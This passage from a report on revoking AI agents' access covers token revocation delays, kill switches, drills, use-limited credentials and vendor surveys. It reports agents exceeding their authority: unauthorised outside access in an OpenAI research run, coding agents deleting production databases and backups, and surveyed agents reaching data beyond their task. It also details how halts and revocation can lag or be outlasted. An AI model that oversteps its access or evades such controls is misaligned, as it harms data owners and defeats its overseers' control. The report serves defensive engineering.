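ERNW also tested how many Microsoft services support these signals. It requested tokens for every known service, received them for 780, and could read 740. Only 33 of these (4.5%) showed support. They included Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph, an interface through which programs reach many Microsoft services, but not Azure's storage service or its store for keys and passwords. Outside companies cannot add their own services directly, although a Microsoft network product offers some indirect protection.

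Even when a service accepts signals from Entra ID, the program chooses which kind of token to request. ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs regularly request ordinary tokens from such services. An agent that does the same keeps its access until the token expires, whatever events Entra ID sends.

Microsoft also lets tokens that rely on signals last much longer, up to 28 hours, because it expects events to end access when necessary. In ERNW's sample, 7 of the 33 services issued these longer tokens. If the reason for removal isn't on the list of events, the wait at such a service could rise from about an hour to more than a day. Requiring users to sign in at set intervals shortens the token's life to 60 to 90 minutes, so companies that use these services should probably set one.

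Agents with their own identities may benefit less from continuous access evaluation than agents that use a person's identity. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities (preview)*, as documented in 2025, covered software accounts only when they used Microsoft Graph. It excluded managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's Azure cloud platform maintains for software. However, an administrator can disable an agent's separate identity without signing out the person who uses the agent.

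### Documented and measured delays

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, updated in August 2026, gives different times for policy changes and group changes. It also says that removing someone from a group generally takes longer than adding them, and that changes to groups within groups take longer still. A company that timed how soon new employees gained access would therefore underestimate how long removals take.

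Microsoft's figures also depend on the kind of change. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, a change to an Azure role can take up to 10 minutes to take effect, but a change to a managed identity's roles or groups can take several hours because the services behind these identities cache information for around 24 hours.

| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud: edit an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
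| Google Cloud: change a group's members | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| Microsoft: disable a user or cancel sessions, at services that receive signals | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| Microsoft: change a group's members or an access policy | Up to 1 day, or 2 hours for some policy updates |
| Azure: change a role | Up to 10 minutes |
| Azure: change a managed identity's groups or roles | Several hours |

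These times are not guaranteed. Google gives no upper limit, and Microsoft's one-day figure is for copying between Entra ID and services such as Exchange and SharePoint. For an urgent group change, Microsoft recommends also cancelling the user's sessions. If an agent uses a person's login, this signs out the person too.

ERNW independently timed Microsoft's signals at four services. It triggered each event three times and sent a request every 10 seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly took 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange frequently took up to 5 minutes, even after a password reset. Microsoft Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Rules about network location took effect at once in every test, probably because the services already hold a copy of these rules and don't have to wait for a message.

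All these results are within Microsoft's 15 minutes, but three runs per combination can't rule out occasional long delays. If 1 revocation in 10 took an hour, three tests would miss the problem 73% of the time. ERNW treats the times as indications rather than precise values.

Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* reports how long access lasted after disabling an account at Google or Microsoft, or attaching a rule that denied everything at AWS or Alibaba. Access ended after about 4 seconds at AWS, 5 at Google, 7 at Alibaba and 14 at Microsoft. One person ran these tests, with few runs and one account at a time. The Google result is consistent with the documented 2 minutes, which applies to editing a policy rather than disabling an account. Companies should plan around the documented times and their own tests, and treat figures like Kabinet's as the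 best case.

Reversing a mistaken removal takes time too. If an administrator disables the wrong account and immediately re-enables it, Microsoft says access typically returns after 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange. Fast revocation is therefore more attractive when the company can remove one agent without affecting the person it works for.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

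OpenAI's security guide treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. A token may remain valid with another service after a task ends, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already in progress. In the example, the technician closed the payroll agent's program at 10:20, but the customer database accepted its key until 14:05. If the analyst had restarted the program at 11:00, it could have resumed work on customer records.

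An agent can keep working with company data after its permissions are removed. If it has already downloaded a payroll table to a laptop, it can still merge and save the data there after every company system has refused its requests. Similarly, Microsoft warns that a person editing a shared document with others may keep access after it is revoked, until they close the document.

Some products both halt an agent and block its credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer could test the vendor's claims by trying to restart the agent and use its old credentials elsewhere.

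The most precise published halt time is for OpenAI's research systems, where Control Room, a central service introduced in November 2026, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job receives an identifier and sends it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks the identifier with Control Room, which refuses any job that someone has terminated. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier approvals, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

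The check is in the software that runs the model because research code varies between teams and changes often. A job can't keep receiving output by ignoring an order to stop. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests, so a fault stops legitimate research as well as dangerous work.

OpenAI gives two starting points for the 35 seconds. In its announcement, the time runs from the decision, but in a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, it runs from when Control Room receives the instruction. The two are the same if software makes the decision and sends the instruction immediately. If a person decides and then takes ten minutes to find the right job, only the second is accurate.

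CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that an agent's process may continue after it can no longer obtain model output. A file transfer that the agent had already started could therefore finish. The 35-second figure is a good measure of how soon the model stops choosing new actions, but the agent's activity may take longer to stop. The figure also applies only to OpenAI's research systems, not to the agents its customers run.

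In September 2026, before the company announced Control Room, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a research agent's unauthorised outside access after about 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. A faster switch shortens only the steps after the decision to stop an agent. For some research work, OpenAI also limits the decision time by expecting staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning is false. If the decision took 30 minutes and the halt took 35 seconds, the decision would account for 98% of the total time.

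An ordinary company could build a similar switch into the gateway that its agents use to reach AI models. At the invented company, the gateway log lists 2,000 of the 6,500 known agents, so the switch could stop about 31% of them. The company would have to stop the others on each device or in each vendor's software.

### Withdrawing permissions from commercial agents

A product may also lack a working way to withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) tested the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes in May and June 2026. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, then requested tasks that needed this access. They then withdrew the permission, repeated the request and checked whether the product's menus showed the change.

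Michael and Roesner found that most of the products let users change permissions after granting them. The clearest exception was Claude Cowork, which did not let users revoke access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the permission, but older sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened, although the app's warning had suggested otherwise. As far as they could determine, users could permanently remove the access only by uninstalling the app or through the operating system, if it offered such a control.

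ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so there was nothing to withdraw. The Claude chatbot had a "needs approval" setting, but it sometimes inferred permission from the user's request and created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times. Changing a permission from "always allow" to "needs approval" may therefore remove less access than an administrator expects, and a company that wants to end the access should block the tool.

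The study tested whether withdrawal worked, not how long it took, and vendors may have changed their products since. Cowork is the important case for measuring time to revoke, because a company that checked only a new session would record a successful removal. The drill should also reopen old sessions, since an employee could do so weeks later.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those six allowed it only between sessions, so a long-running agent would keep its permissions until its session ended.

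### Running a revocation drill

An organisation can measure time to revoke directly by removing a test agent's access and recording when each system starts refusing the agent. The test agent should hold the same kinds of credentials as real agents but have access only to harmless records. OpenAI recommends that organisations run response drills before giving agents broad autonomy.

In a drill at the invented company, the test agent sends a request every second to each of ten systems. A reviewer records the time of the decision and asks an administrator to remove the access through the usual procedure. For each system, the clock stops at the first refusal after the last successful request. A system may refuse one request and then accept a later one, because a cloud service runs on many servers that receive a change at different moments. If a system refuses at 40 seconds, accepts at 42 and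 refuses every request from 43 onwards, the result is 43 seconds.

The test agent should keep trying to renew its tokens, as a real agent would, because otherwise an ordinary expiry could look like a successful revocation. It should also start a sub-agent with its own token. The log has to distinguish refusals from timeouts and rate limits, since an overloaded database that doesn't answer hasn't revoked anything. At ten requests a second, a day-long drill would make 864,000 requests, so the agent could slow to one request a minute after the first ten minutes. Later times would then be accurate only to the minute, which is enough for delays of hours.

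Administrators who know about a drill in advance will probably act faster than usual. The company can use announced drills to time its systems, but it needs a few unannounced ones to measure how quickly people normally respond.

Suppose the company runs 20 drills. In 18 of them, the agent loses access to every system within 3 minutes, with a mean of 90 seconds. In the other two, one system still accepts the agent after 24 hours, when the company stops measuring. The summary depends heavily on how the company treats these two drills.

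| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean, leaving out the two open drills | 1.5 minutes |
| Mean, counting each open drill as 24 hours | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Mean, if both had closed after 14 days | About 34 hours |
| Median | 100 seconds |
| Slowest system | Still open after 24 hours |
| Share finished within 3 minutes | 90% |

None of the means describes both a typical drill and the failures. Leaving out the open drills makes the result look excellent, and this could easily happen by accident, because an unfinished removal has no end time to enter in a spreadsheet. AWS's metric has this weakness because it averages over revocations. Counting the open drills as 24 hours gives a mean of 2 hours 25 minutes, which is far from what happened in any drill and would change if the company had stopped measuring at 12 hours.

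The median doesn't depend on how long the unfinished drills last. With 20 drills, it is 100 seconds, midway between the tenth and eleventh shortest times of 95 and 105 seconds. It would stay under 3 minutes even if nine drills never finished, so it can't be the only measure. The slowest system shows where to look for the fault, such as a key that nobody disabled or a group change that never arrived.

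Any drill still open at the time limit counts as a failure in the share finished on time, however long it lasts. The company should set the limit before it sees the results, perhaps at 15 minutes for systems that use Microsoft's signals and longer where access ends only when it expires. With 20 drills, a result of 90% is compatible with a true share of about 70% to 97%, so a fall to 85% in the next round would be weak evidence of a real change.

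The share of removals completed in time should count drills, not systems. The 20 drills tested ten systems each, and 198 of the 200 tests ended in time, or 99%. But an agent with one open system still has access, and this happened in 2 of the 20 drills, so only 90% of drills ended in time.

A drill can't detect a credential that the company doesn't know an agent has. If the analyst's agent had never appeared in the inventory, nobody would have known to disable the sales team's key, but a test agent with a complete list of credentials would still have passed. The company could also take a random sample of agents it retired in the past month, ask their former users which keys and accounts they had connected, and test whether each one still works.

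## How much an agent can do before revocation takes effect

A person who keeps access to a file store for seven minutes too long might open a dozen more files, while an AI agent could open hundreds. Time to revoke is the same in both cases because it measures only how long the access lasted. To compare the two cases, a company has to estimate how many actions each could take in that time.

### Speed times remaining time

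An agent's exposure is the number of actions it can take between the decision to remove its access and the moment a system refuses it:

exposure = actions per second × seconds of access remaining

If access ends only when a token expires, an agent can keep acting for the rest of the token's life. Suppose an agent takes 2 actions a second and has a 60-minute token. If the company revokes its access just after it receives the token, the agent can take up to 7,200 more actions. If the company revokes access at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 3,600. If a policy change ends the access instead, the delay at Google Cloud is typically 2 minutes, enough for 240 actions, and potentially 7 minutes or longer, enough for 840 or more.

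The table compares this agent with a person who takes one action every 30 seconds and a slower agent that takes one every 3.75 seconds.

| Access remaining | Person | Slower agent | Agent at 2 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 | 32 | 240 |
| 7 minutes | 14 | 112 | 840 |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 480 | 3,600 |
| 60 minutes | 120 | 960 | 7,200 |

The slower speed comes from *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which timed an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step. An agent that waits for its model before every action is therefore unlikely to reach 2 actions a second. But eight sub-agents working in parallel at that pace would, and an agent can also write a script that sends requests without waiting for the model. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, the attackers' AI made thousands of requests at its peak, often several a second.

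The speed in the formula should be the agent's speed while it is working, rather than its average over the day. The invented company's agents take 200 actions a day. An agent working at 2 actions a second would finish all 200 in 100 seconds, whereas the daily average implies only about 8 actions during the life of a 60-minute token. An attacker who controlled the agent would have no reason to stop at 200, so for a compromised agent the company should use the highest speed that its systems accept.

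Halting the agent also ends its exposure, provided nobody else has its credentials. In the payroll example, a technician closed the agent's program 40 minutes after the decision. At 2 actions a second, the agent could have taken 4,800 actions by then. Closing the program would not have stopped an attacker who had copied the sales team's key. The attacker could have used the key for the full 4 hours 25 minutes until an administrator disabled it, long enough for 31,800 actions at the same rate.

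### Four ways to end access

Parakhin (2026), a data engineer at Okta, compares revocation to a problem in processor design in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of data from shared memory, so when one core changes a value, the others may keep using the old one. A token is similarly a copy of a permission that can be out of date. Parakhin matches four ways of ending access to the methods processors use to handle stale copies, and gives the largest number of unauthorised actions possible under each.

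| Strategy | What ends the access | Most actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Notify at once | The issuer sends a message that cancels the credential | speed × delivery time |
| Check at intervals | The next check with the issuer finds the revocation | speed × (delivery time + time between checks) |
| Wait for expiry | The credential reaches its expiry time | speed × credential's life |
| Limit the number of uses | The credential runs out after n uses, and the issuer refuses a new one | n |

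Microsoft's revocation signals, a form of immediate notification, have a documented maximum delay of 15 minutes, during which an agent taking 2 actions a second could take 1,800 more. The first three bounds are proportional to the agent's speed, so an agent that becomes twice as fast has twice the exposure unless the company also halves the delay. The bound for a use limit doesn't depend on speed.

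### Why a use limit works at any speed

Suppose a credential can be used n times, and the agent has used it k times when the company revokes its access. The agent can still use it n − k more times, because the systems that accept the credential only count uses and haven't been notified of the revocation. After that, the agent needs a new credential, which the issuer refuses to grant. The number of unauthorised actions is therefore at most n − k, which can't exceed n.

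If a credential is limited to 50 actions, an agent taking 2 actions a second uses them up within 25 seconds and one taking 100 a second does so within half a second, but neither can take more than 50. If the revocation comes at a random point in the batch, about 25 actions remain on average. By contrast, an agent with a rate limit of 10 requests a minute could still make 600 in an hour, because its credential stays valid.

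The proof assumes that the issuer already has a record of the revocation when the agent comes back. If the record takes time to arrive, the agent can renew in the meantime, and speed matters again:

exposure ≤ speed × time until the issuer knows + n

With a limit of 50 actions and a 2-minute delay, an agent taking 2 actions a second could take up to 290 actions, 50 before it reaches the limit and 240 during the delay. Something other than the agent must count the actions, since a compromised agent could ignore its own count.

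A use limit doesn't limit how long a credential lasts. An agent that spreads 200 actions evenly over a day would take six hours to make 50 uses, while a one-hour token would allow it only about 8. An idle agent could keep its unused allowance for months. The company can avoid this by giving each credential both limits, so that exposure is the smaller of n and speed × remaining life. With a limit of 50 uses and an hour of remaining life, the use limit is tighter for any agent that takes more than one action every 72 seconds.

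*SAGA* (2025), a security design for agents that contact one another, uses tokens with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The receiving agent counts the requests and closes the connection when the other agent presents an expired or used-up token. A higher maximum lets agents contact the central provider less often, but it increases the damage a compromised agent could do.

### Parakhin's simulation

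Parakhin tested the four strategies in a simulation with three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 120 runs in total. The simulation measured time in ticks, which have no fixed length in seconds. No scenario had more than 10 agents, and none involved a real agent or sign-in service.

In the customer-records scenario, one agent updates sales data at 100 actions per tick, and the issuer revokes its access at the start. The agent took 500 unauthorised actions with immediate notification, which takes 5 ticks, and 2,400 with checks every 23 ticks. It took 6,000 when access lasted until the 60-tick token expired, and 50 when the token was limited to 50 uses.

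| Average unauthorised actions | Notify at once | Check at intervals | Wait for expiry | Limit uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Banking | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Unusual behaviour | 108 | 10.8 | 2,951 | 16 |

All ten runs of the customer-records scenario gave identical results because nothing in it was random. The exact match with the formulas shows only that the program carries out the same arithmetic, although Parakhin considers it a confirmation of the bounds. The match for interval checks also depends on a delivery time of 1 tick, but the set-up lists 5. With 5 ticks the bound would be 2,800, so the result is still within it. The 120-fold gap between expiry and the use limit depends on the chosen settings. With a limit of 500 uses, the gap would be twelvefold, and the use limit would do no better than immediate notification.

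The use limit ranked third in the banking scenario, where revocation has to pass down a chain of three agents. Each agent acts in about half of the ticks, so it would need about 120 ticks to make its 60 allowed uses. The tokens had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came, so waiting for them to expire was slightly better than relying on the use limit. The invented company's slow agent showed the same effect, and a credential with both limits would have avoided it.

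In the third scenario, an agent suddenly starts taking 12 actions per tick, and monitoring software revokes its access automatically. Immediate notification did ten times worse than interval checks because the agent kept acting while the messages went out. The result for expiry has little meaning because the token lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the 2,951 actions are just how many the agent took before the run ended. Parakhin's headline figure of a 184-fold advantage for the use limit would therefore have been larger in a longer run and smaller with a shorter-lived token.

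Parakhin concludes that agents taking more than about 10 actions a second should not have credentials limited only by time. The simulation can't support a per-second threshold, because its ticks have no fixed length. By the break-even calculation above, limiting the number of uses can help much slower agents too.

### Keeping one count for a task

A use limit caps how many actions an agent can take after revocation, but it does little before then if credentials renew automatically. An agent could still take 7,200 actions in an hour by using 144 credentials in turn, each limited to 50 uses. To cap the total for a task, the issuer has to track how many actions it has already allowed.

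Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, show that an agent can repeat an action even when each token works only once. For example, a user approves one $500 transfer, which succeeds, but the confirmation is lost. The agent asks again, the issuer provides a new single-use token, and the user pays twice. The researchers tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. The agents made an equivalent second request in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

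In their tests, an issuer that tracked only individual tokens blocked every reuse of an old token but granted a new one for every repeated request. They propose keeping a permanent record of the approval, the action and the remaining uses. The system reserves a use in this record before it acts, and every retry carries the same identifier, so the receiving service can recognise a duplicate. This prevented all duplicates in the tests, as long as the receiving service honoured the identifier. An ordinary central record on a server worked equally well, so the protection comes from the record and not from a special kind of token.

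The same record determines what happens when a revocation and an action arrive at almost the same time. If the revocation comes first, the action can't start, but if the agent has already reserved the use, the action goes ahead.

Separate limits for several agents can also add up to more than anyone intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two purchasing agents. Each is allowed to buy one, so together they can buy two. Similarly, if an agent with 50 uses gives 50 more to each of three sub-agents, the total exposure is 200. If all four draw on one shared count, the exposure remains 50.

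### Harm per action

Limiting the number of actions an agent can take doesn't limit the harm each one does. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, according to Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Even a single-use credential would have allowed the deletion, and few of the revocation methods in the previous section work within nine seconds. Requiring a person's approval for deletions, or keeping backups out of the agent's reach, would have been more useful.

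To show what fast agents can do before their tokens expire, Parakhin cites a similar case in which an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. This example only weakly supports the argument if one call was enough there too. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging actions within the limit, and leaves this as an open problem.

For reading data, a company can partly solve it by also limiting the size of each request:

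records exposed ≤ uses left × records per request

Suppose an agent at the invented company has 50 uses left on a customer database with 200,000 contacts. It can read 50 contacts if each request returns one, and 50,000 if each returns 1,000. If the database allows a full export, the agent can take all 200,000 in a single use. The amount of data it can read therefore depends on the request size at least as much as on the use limit. The company could set lower limits for more serious actions, such as 50 uses for looking up a contact and one for changing bank details.

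Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's access to a data source blocks only future reads, so any copies the agent has stored need separate controls on their use and release. Nobody can recall information that has reached a recipient, such as the spreadsheet that the payroll agent emailed to the wrong address.

Requests an agent sent before revocation can still take effect afterwards. Revoking the credential behind a submitted payment doesn't cancel the payment, because only the service processing it can do that. If the connection times out, the company may not know whether the payment went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of such requests and treating their share of the limit as possibly used until the service confirms the outcome. A company that counts an agent's actions after revocation should list unresolved requests separately, since a log of completed actions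 would omit them.

### What the checks cost

A low use limit reduces exposure but requires more renewals. Parakhin calculates an overhead of 2% for a limit of 50 uses and 10% for a limit of 10. These figures are the share of actions that require a renewal (1 ÷ n, where n is the use limit), not measurements. They don't show how much slower the agent becomes, which depends on how long a renewal takes. In the customer-records scenario, 50 actions take half a tick and a renewal takes a whole tick, so an agent that waited for each renewal would take three times as long to do its work.

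*Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives a better idea of how long a renewal might take. It tested a cloud service that makes a similar check, deciding whether to allow each action before an agent takes it. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99% took less than 77, not counting network time. If a renewal also takes 53 milliseconds, the table below shows how much time renewals would take for an agent taking 2 actions a second. The last column assumes that all 1.3 million daily actions at the invented company use such credentials.

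| Use limit | Actions that need a renewal | Extra working time | Renewals a day at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% | 1,300,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1% | 130,000 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.2% | 26,000 |

For this agent, a limit of 50 adds almost no working time. For an agent taking 100 actions a second, the same limit would add about 11% to the working time, and a limit of 10 would add 53%. So the limit slows the most exposed agents the most. They could request each new credential before the old one runs out, but then they would sometimes have nearly 100 uses available when a revocation came.

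*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that systems should be able to check for revocation without unacceptable delay, because agents typically work on longer timescales than programs that call one another automatically. The research agenda, published in July by authors from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, makes this point briefly in a footnote and gives no measurements. The available timings support the claim for agents that wait for a model between actions. At 3.75 seconds per step, a 53-millisecond check before every action would add only 1.4% to the time each step takes. The claim is less convincing for agents that run scripts at high speed.

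Checks on the agent's own machine can be much faster. In tests of *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do, local checks took at most 0.008% of the total time. They compared each action with a list of permissions, scanned it for sensitive data and logged it. However, local checks are fast because they don't contact the issuer, so they can enforce a revocation only after the machine has been notified of it. This brings back the delay that a use limit is meant to avoid.

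Use limits also make agents depend on the issuer. If the sign-in service fails, an agent taking 2 actions a second with a limit of 50 actions has to stop within 25 seconds, while an agent with a one-hour token could continue for half an hour on average. A company might accept that risk of interruption for agents that can change payroll records, and choose a higher limit for those that only read public documents.

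## What surveys of organisations report

Few organisations publish measurements of their own agents, so most evidence about organisations in general comes from surveys. Security vendors sponsored the most widely reported surveys of 2026. Palo Alto Networks' survey, the source of its ratio of 79 agents per person, also asked about data access and credentials. Delinea (2026) surveyed ordinary employees as well as IT leaders. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) presents a smaller survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a survey that the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance ran for the vendor Aembit. The two latest surveys are Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) and one from Illumio, summarised in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026).

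| Sponsor | What it sells | Respondents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aembit | Access control for software and agents | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network and identity security | 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers | March and April 2026 |
| Cequence Security | Security for applications and agents | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Published August 2026 |
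| Delinea | Identity security | 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees, at organisations with at least 500 employees | Published September 2026 |
| Salt Security | Security for agents and the interfaces between programs | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Published October 2026 |
| Illumio | Software that limits connections between systems | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Reported October 2026 |

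### Access to data

According to Palo Alto Networks, 40% of AI agents have access to organisational data. This is the closest survey figure to the access measure because it is a share of agents, not organisations. But organisational data is broader than sensitive data, since even a shared calendar would count. The figure is also probably an average of respondents' estimates, which would give a company with 10 agents as much weight as one with 10,000. If the small company estimated 70% and the large one 10%, the average would be 40%, but only about 10% of their combined agents would have access.

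Delinea's figure is much higher, but it counts organisations. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports that 87% of the IT and security leaders surveyed had experienced or suspected an incident in the past year in which an AI tool or agent accessed sensitive information beyond what its task required. Delinea's own headline uses "saw" instead of "experienced or suspected". Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* mentions the finding straight after reporting that 99.7% of respondents' organisations have a formal policy on AI access, so a reader could think that nearly all respondents had reported such an incident.

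Narrower questions produced much lower figures. About a quarter of Illumio's respondents said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have. In Salt Security's survey, 49.8% had confirmed or suspected an agent action that their organisation did not intend, expect or authorise. Of those, 32.5% said the agent had reached data it should not have had, or about 16% of all respondents.

The gap between 87% and 16% is probably mostly due to differences in what counts as an incident. If the payroll analyst's agent searched every folder it could open to find a meeting date, it would go beyond its task and so fit Delinea's question. A respondent to Salt Security's survey might not count this as an incident, because the analyst's permissions allowed the search. Delinea also asked about AI tools in general, including chatbots that take no actions.

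### Removing access

Palo Alto Networks reports that only 37% of organisations can revoke an AI agent's credentials. Respondents were probably thinking of a procedure or product made specifically for agents, since it is hard to believe that the other 63% can't disable a key or an account. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Aembit, few respondents had no way of revoking an agent's access. The most common methods were disabling the agent's identity and cancelling its active session tokens.

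Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security chiefs and other security executives, also conflicts with Palo Alto Networks' finding that only 37% of respondents can revoke an agent's access at all. In the event of a breach, 26% of Okta's respondents said they could revoke access within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% couldn't identify or stop a rogue agent. It is unclear whether the 55% includes the 26%, but either way more than half believe they can revoke access within hours.

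Respondents were reporting how quickly they believed they could revoke an agent's access, not the results of drills. A security chief who had watched the payroll agent's removal could truthfully answer "minutes" or "hours", depending on which system they had in mind.

In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. The other 58% had one, but Campus Technology notes that it did not necessarily cover every agent or tool. Automatic removal keeps unused access from piling up, but these figures don't measure how quickly a company could cut off an agent during a session.

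Records from real systems are better evidence of leftover access because they don't depend on anyone knowing about the agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the chief executive of Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, discusses the company's finding that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had gone unused since their creation but still had working credentials. The figure may not apply to other organisations, because a vendor usually has data only from its own customers.

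### Detecting and stopping agents

In an EMA survey covered by TechInformed, 32% of organisations said they could detect and contain an agent acting outside its scope within minutes by automated means. Another 55% could detect it within hours but would have to contain it by hand. In Salt Security's survey, 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly in production, and most of the others would have to step in manually or take the whole application offline. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 86% of Salt Security's respondents used at least one agent. If those without agents also answered the question and said no, the share among organisations with agents would be about 20%.

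Organisations report slower detection when asked about a past incident than about their general ability. In EMA's survey, 87% said they could detect an out-of-scope action within minutes or hours. Delinea asked about the most recent time an AI tool or agent accessed data outside its scope, and 55% said detection took a day or longer, while only 19% said they detected it as it happened. The surveys had different respondents, but it's also easier to overestimate a general ability than to misremember a recent incident.

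Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports longer times from a survey by the security company Trellix of 600 security chiefs, who said it took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Insider incidents are those caused by someone or something with legitimate access, and on average AI accounted for only 28% of them at the surveyed companies. Time to revoke would not include the seven hours of detection, during which an agent taking 2 actions a second could take about 50,000 actions.

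### Confidence and practice

Some surveys asked respondents both how confident they were and what their organisations did. Delinea (2026) published one in March, covering over 2,000 IT decision-makers. Token Security commissioned another from the Cloud Security Alliance, covering 418 IT and security professionals, according to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026). The last column of the table shows the smallest possible share of respondents who gave both answers.

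| Survey | Confident answer | Answer about practice | Gave both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence and EMA | 94% confident that agents don't have more access than they need | 67% don't limit new agents to the access their task requires | 61% |
| Illumio | 84% have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 51% don't say they can see and audit every action | 35% |
| Delinea, March | 87% say their identity security is ready for AI automation | 46% say their identity governance for AI is deficient | 33% |
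| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 68% have strong visibility into agents | 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year | 50% |

In the first row, if 94 of every 100 respondents are confident and 67 don't limit access, then at least 61 are confident but don't limit access (94 + 67 − 100 = 61).

The two answers in a row don't always contradict each other. The invented company's security chief could truthfully claim visibility by pointing to an inventory of 6,500 agents, but would have to admit that the company can't audit every action, because the file store's log shows the payroll agent's requests under the analyst's name. Illumio's figures could therefore both be accurate, since an organisation can have visibility of its agents without being able to audit everything they do.

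The gap in EMA's survey is harder to explain away. The 38% who gave new agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically may have believed that the reviews removed any unnecessary access. But 47% of all respondents lacked an automated, central inventory of all their agents, so at least 41% were confident about their agents' access without having such an inventory.

The Token Security result is probably the most informative, because it compares what organisations believe with what happened to them. But a company that has just found hundreds of unknown agents may be confident because its new scanner works. CrowdStrike's customer, for example, had better visibility after its first scan than before.

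Reported confidence also depends on which answers the sponsor counts. In Okta's survey, 47% of security chiefs were confident they could identify all the agents in their environment, but the share falls below 30% if only strong agreement is counted. EMA's 94% combines "very" and "somewhat" confident, whereas Gartner's 13% from 2025 counted only strong agreement. Results also depend on who is asked and what the question covers. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, compared with the 47% of security chiefs asked about agents.

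Teleport (2026), which sells identity software for infrastructure, surveyed 205 respondents and found that the organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of less confident ones. This doesn't show whether confidence makes organisations careless, since confident organisations may have more incidents because they run more agents.

A company that surveys its own teams will learn more by asking about recent events than by asking how confident they are. It could ask when a team last removed an agent's access, how long it took until every system refused the agent, and who checked.

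### Sponsors, samples and definitions

All six main sponsors sell products for the problems their surveys describe. In its announcement, Delinea recommends authorising AI access at the moment of action and says its own product does this. Even a sponsor that reports its results accurately can shape them by asking mostly about problems its product solves.

Announcements can also make survey answers sound more alarming than they were. Cequence Security announced that 31% of agentic AI pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned." According to TechInformed, EMA had asked respondents what happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production, and 19% said they were paused indefinitely and 12% said they were discontinued or abandoned. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents, not of pilots, and the question excluded pilots that reached production.

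Teleport reports that enterprises with over-privileged AI have 4.5 times as many security incidents as those that grant least privilege. The figure comes from dividing 76% by 17%, the shares of each group that reported an incident, so it doesn't measure how many incidents each organisation had. Respondents may also be more likely to call their AI over-privileged after an incident, which would widen the gap even if access had no effect on incidents.

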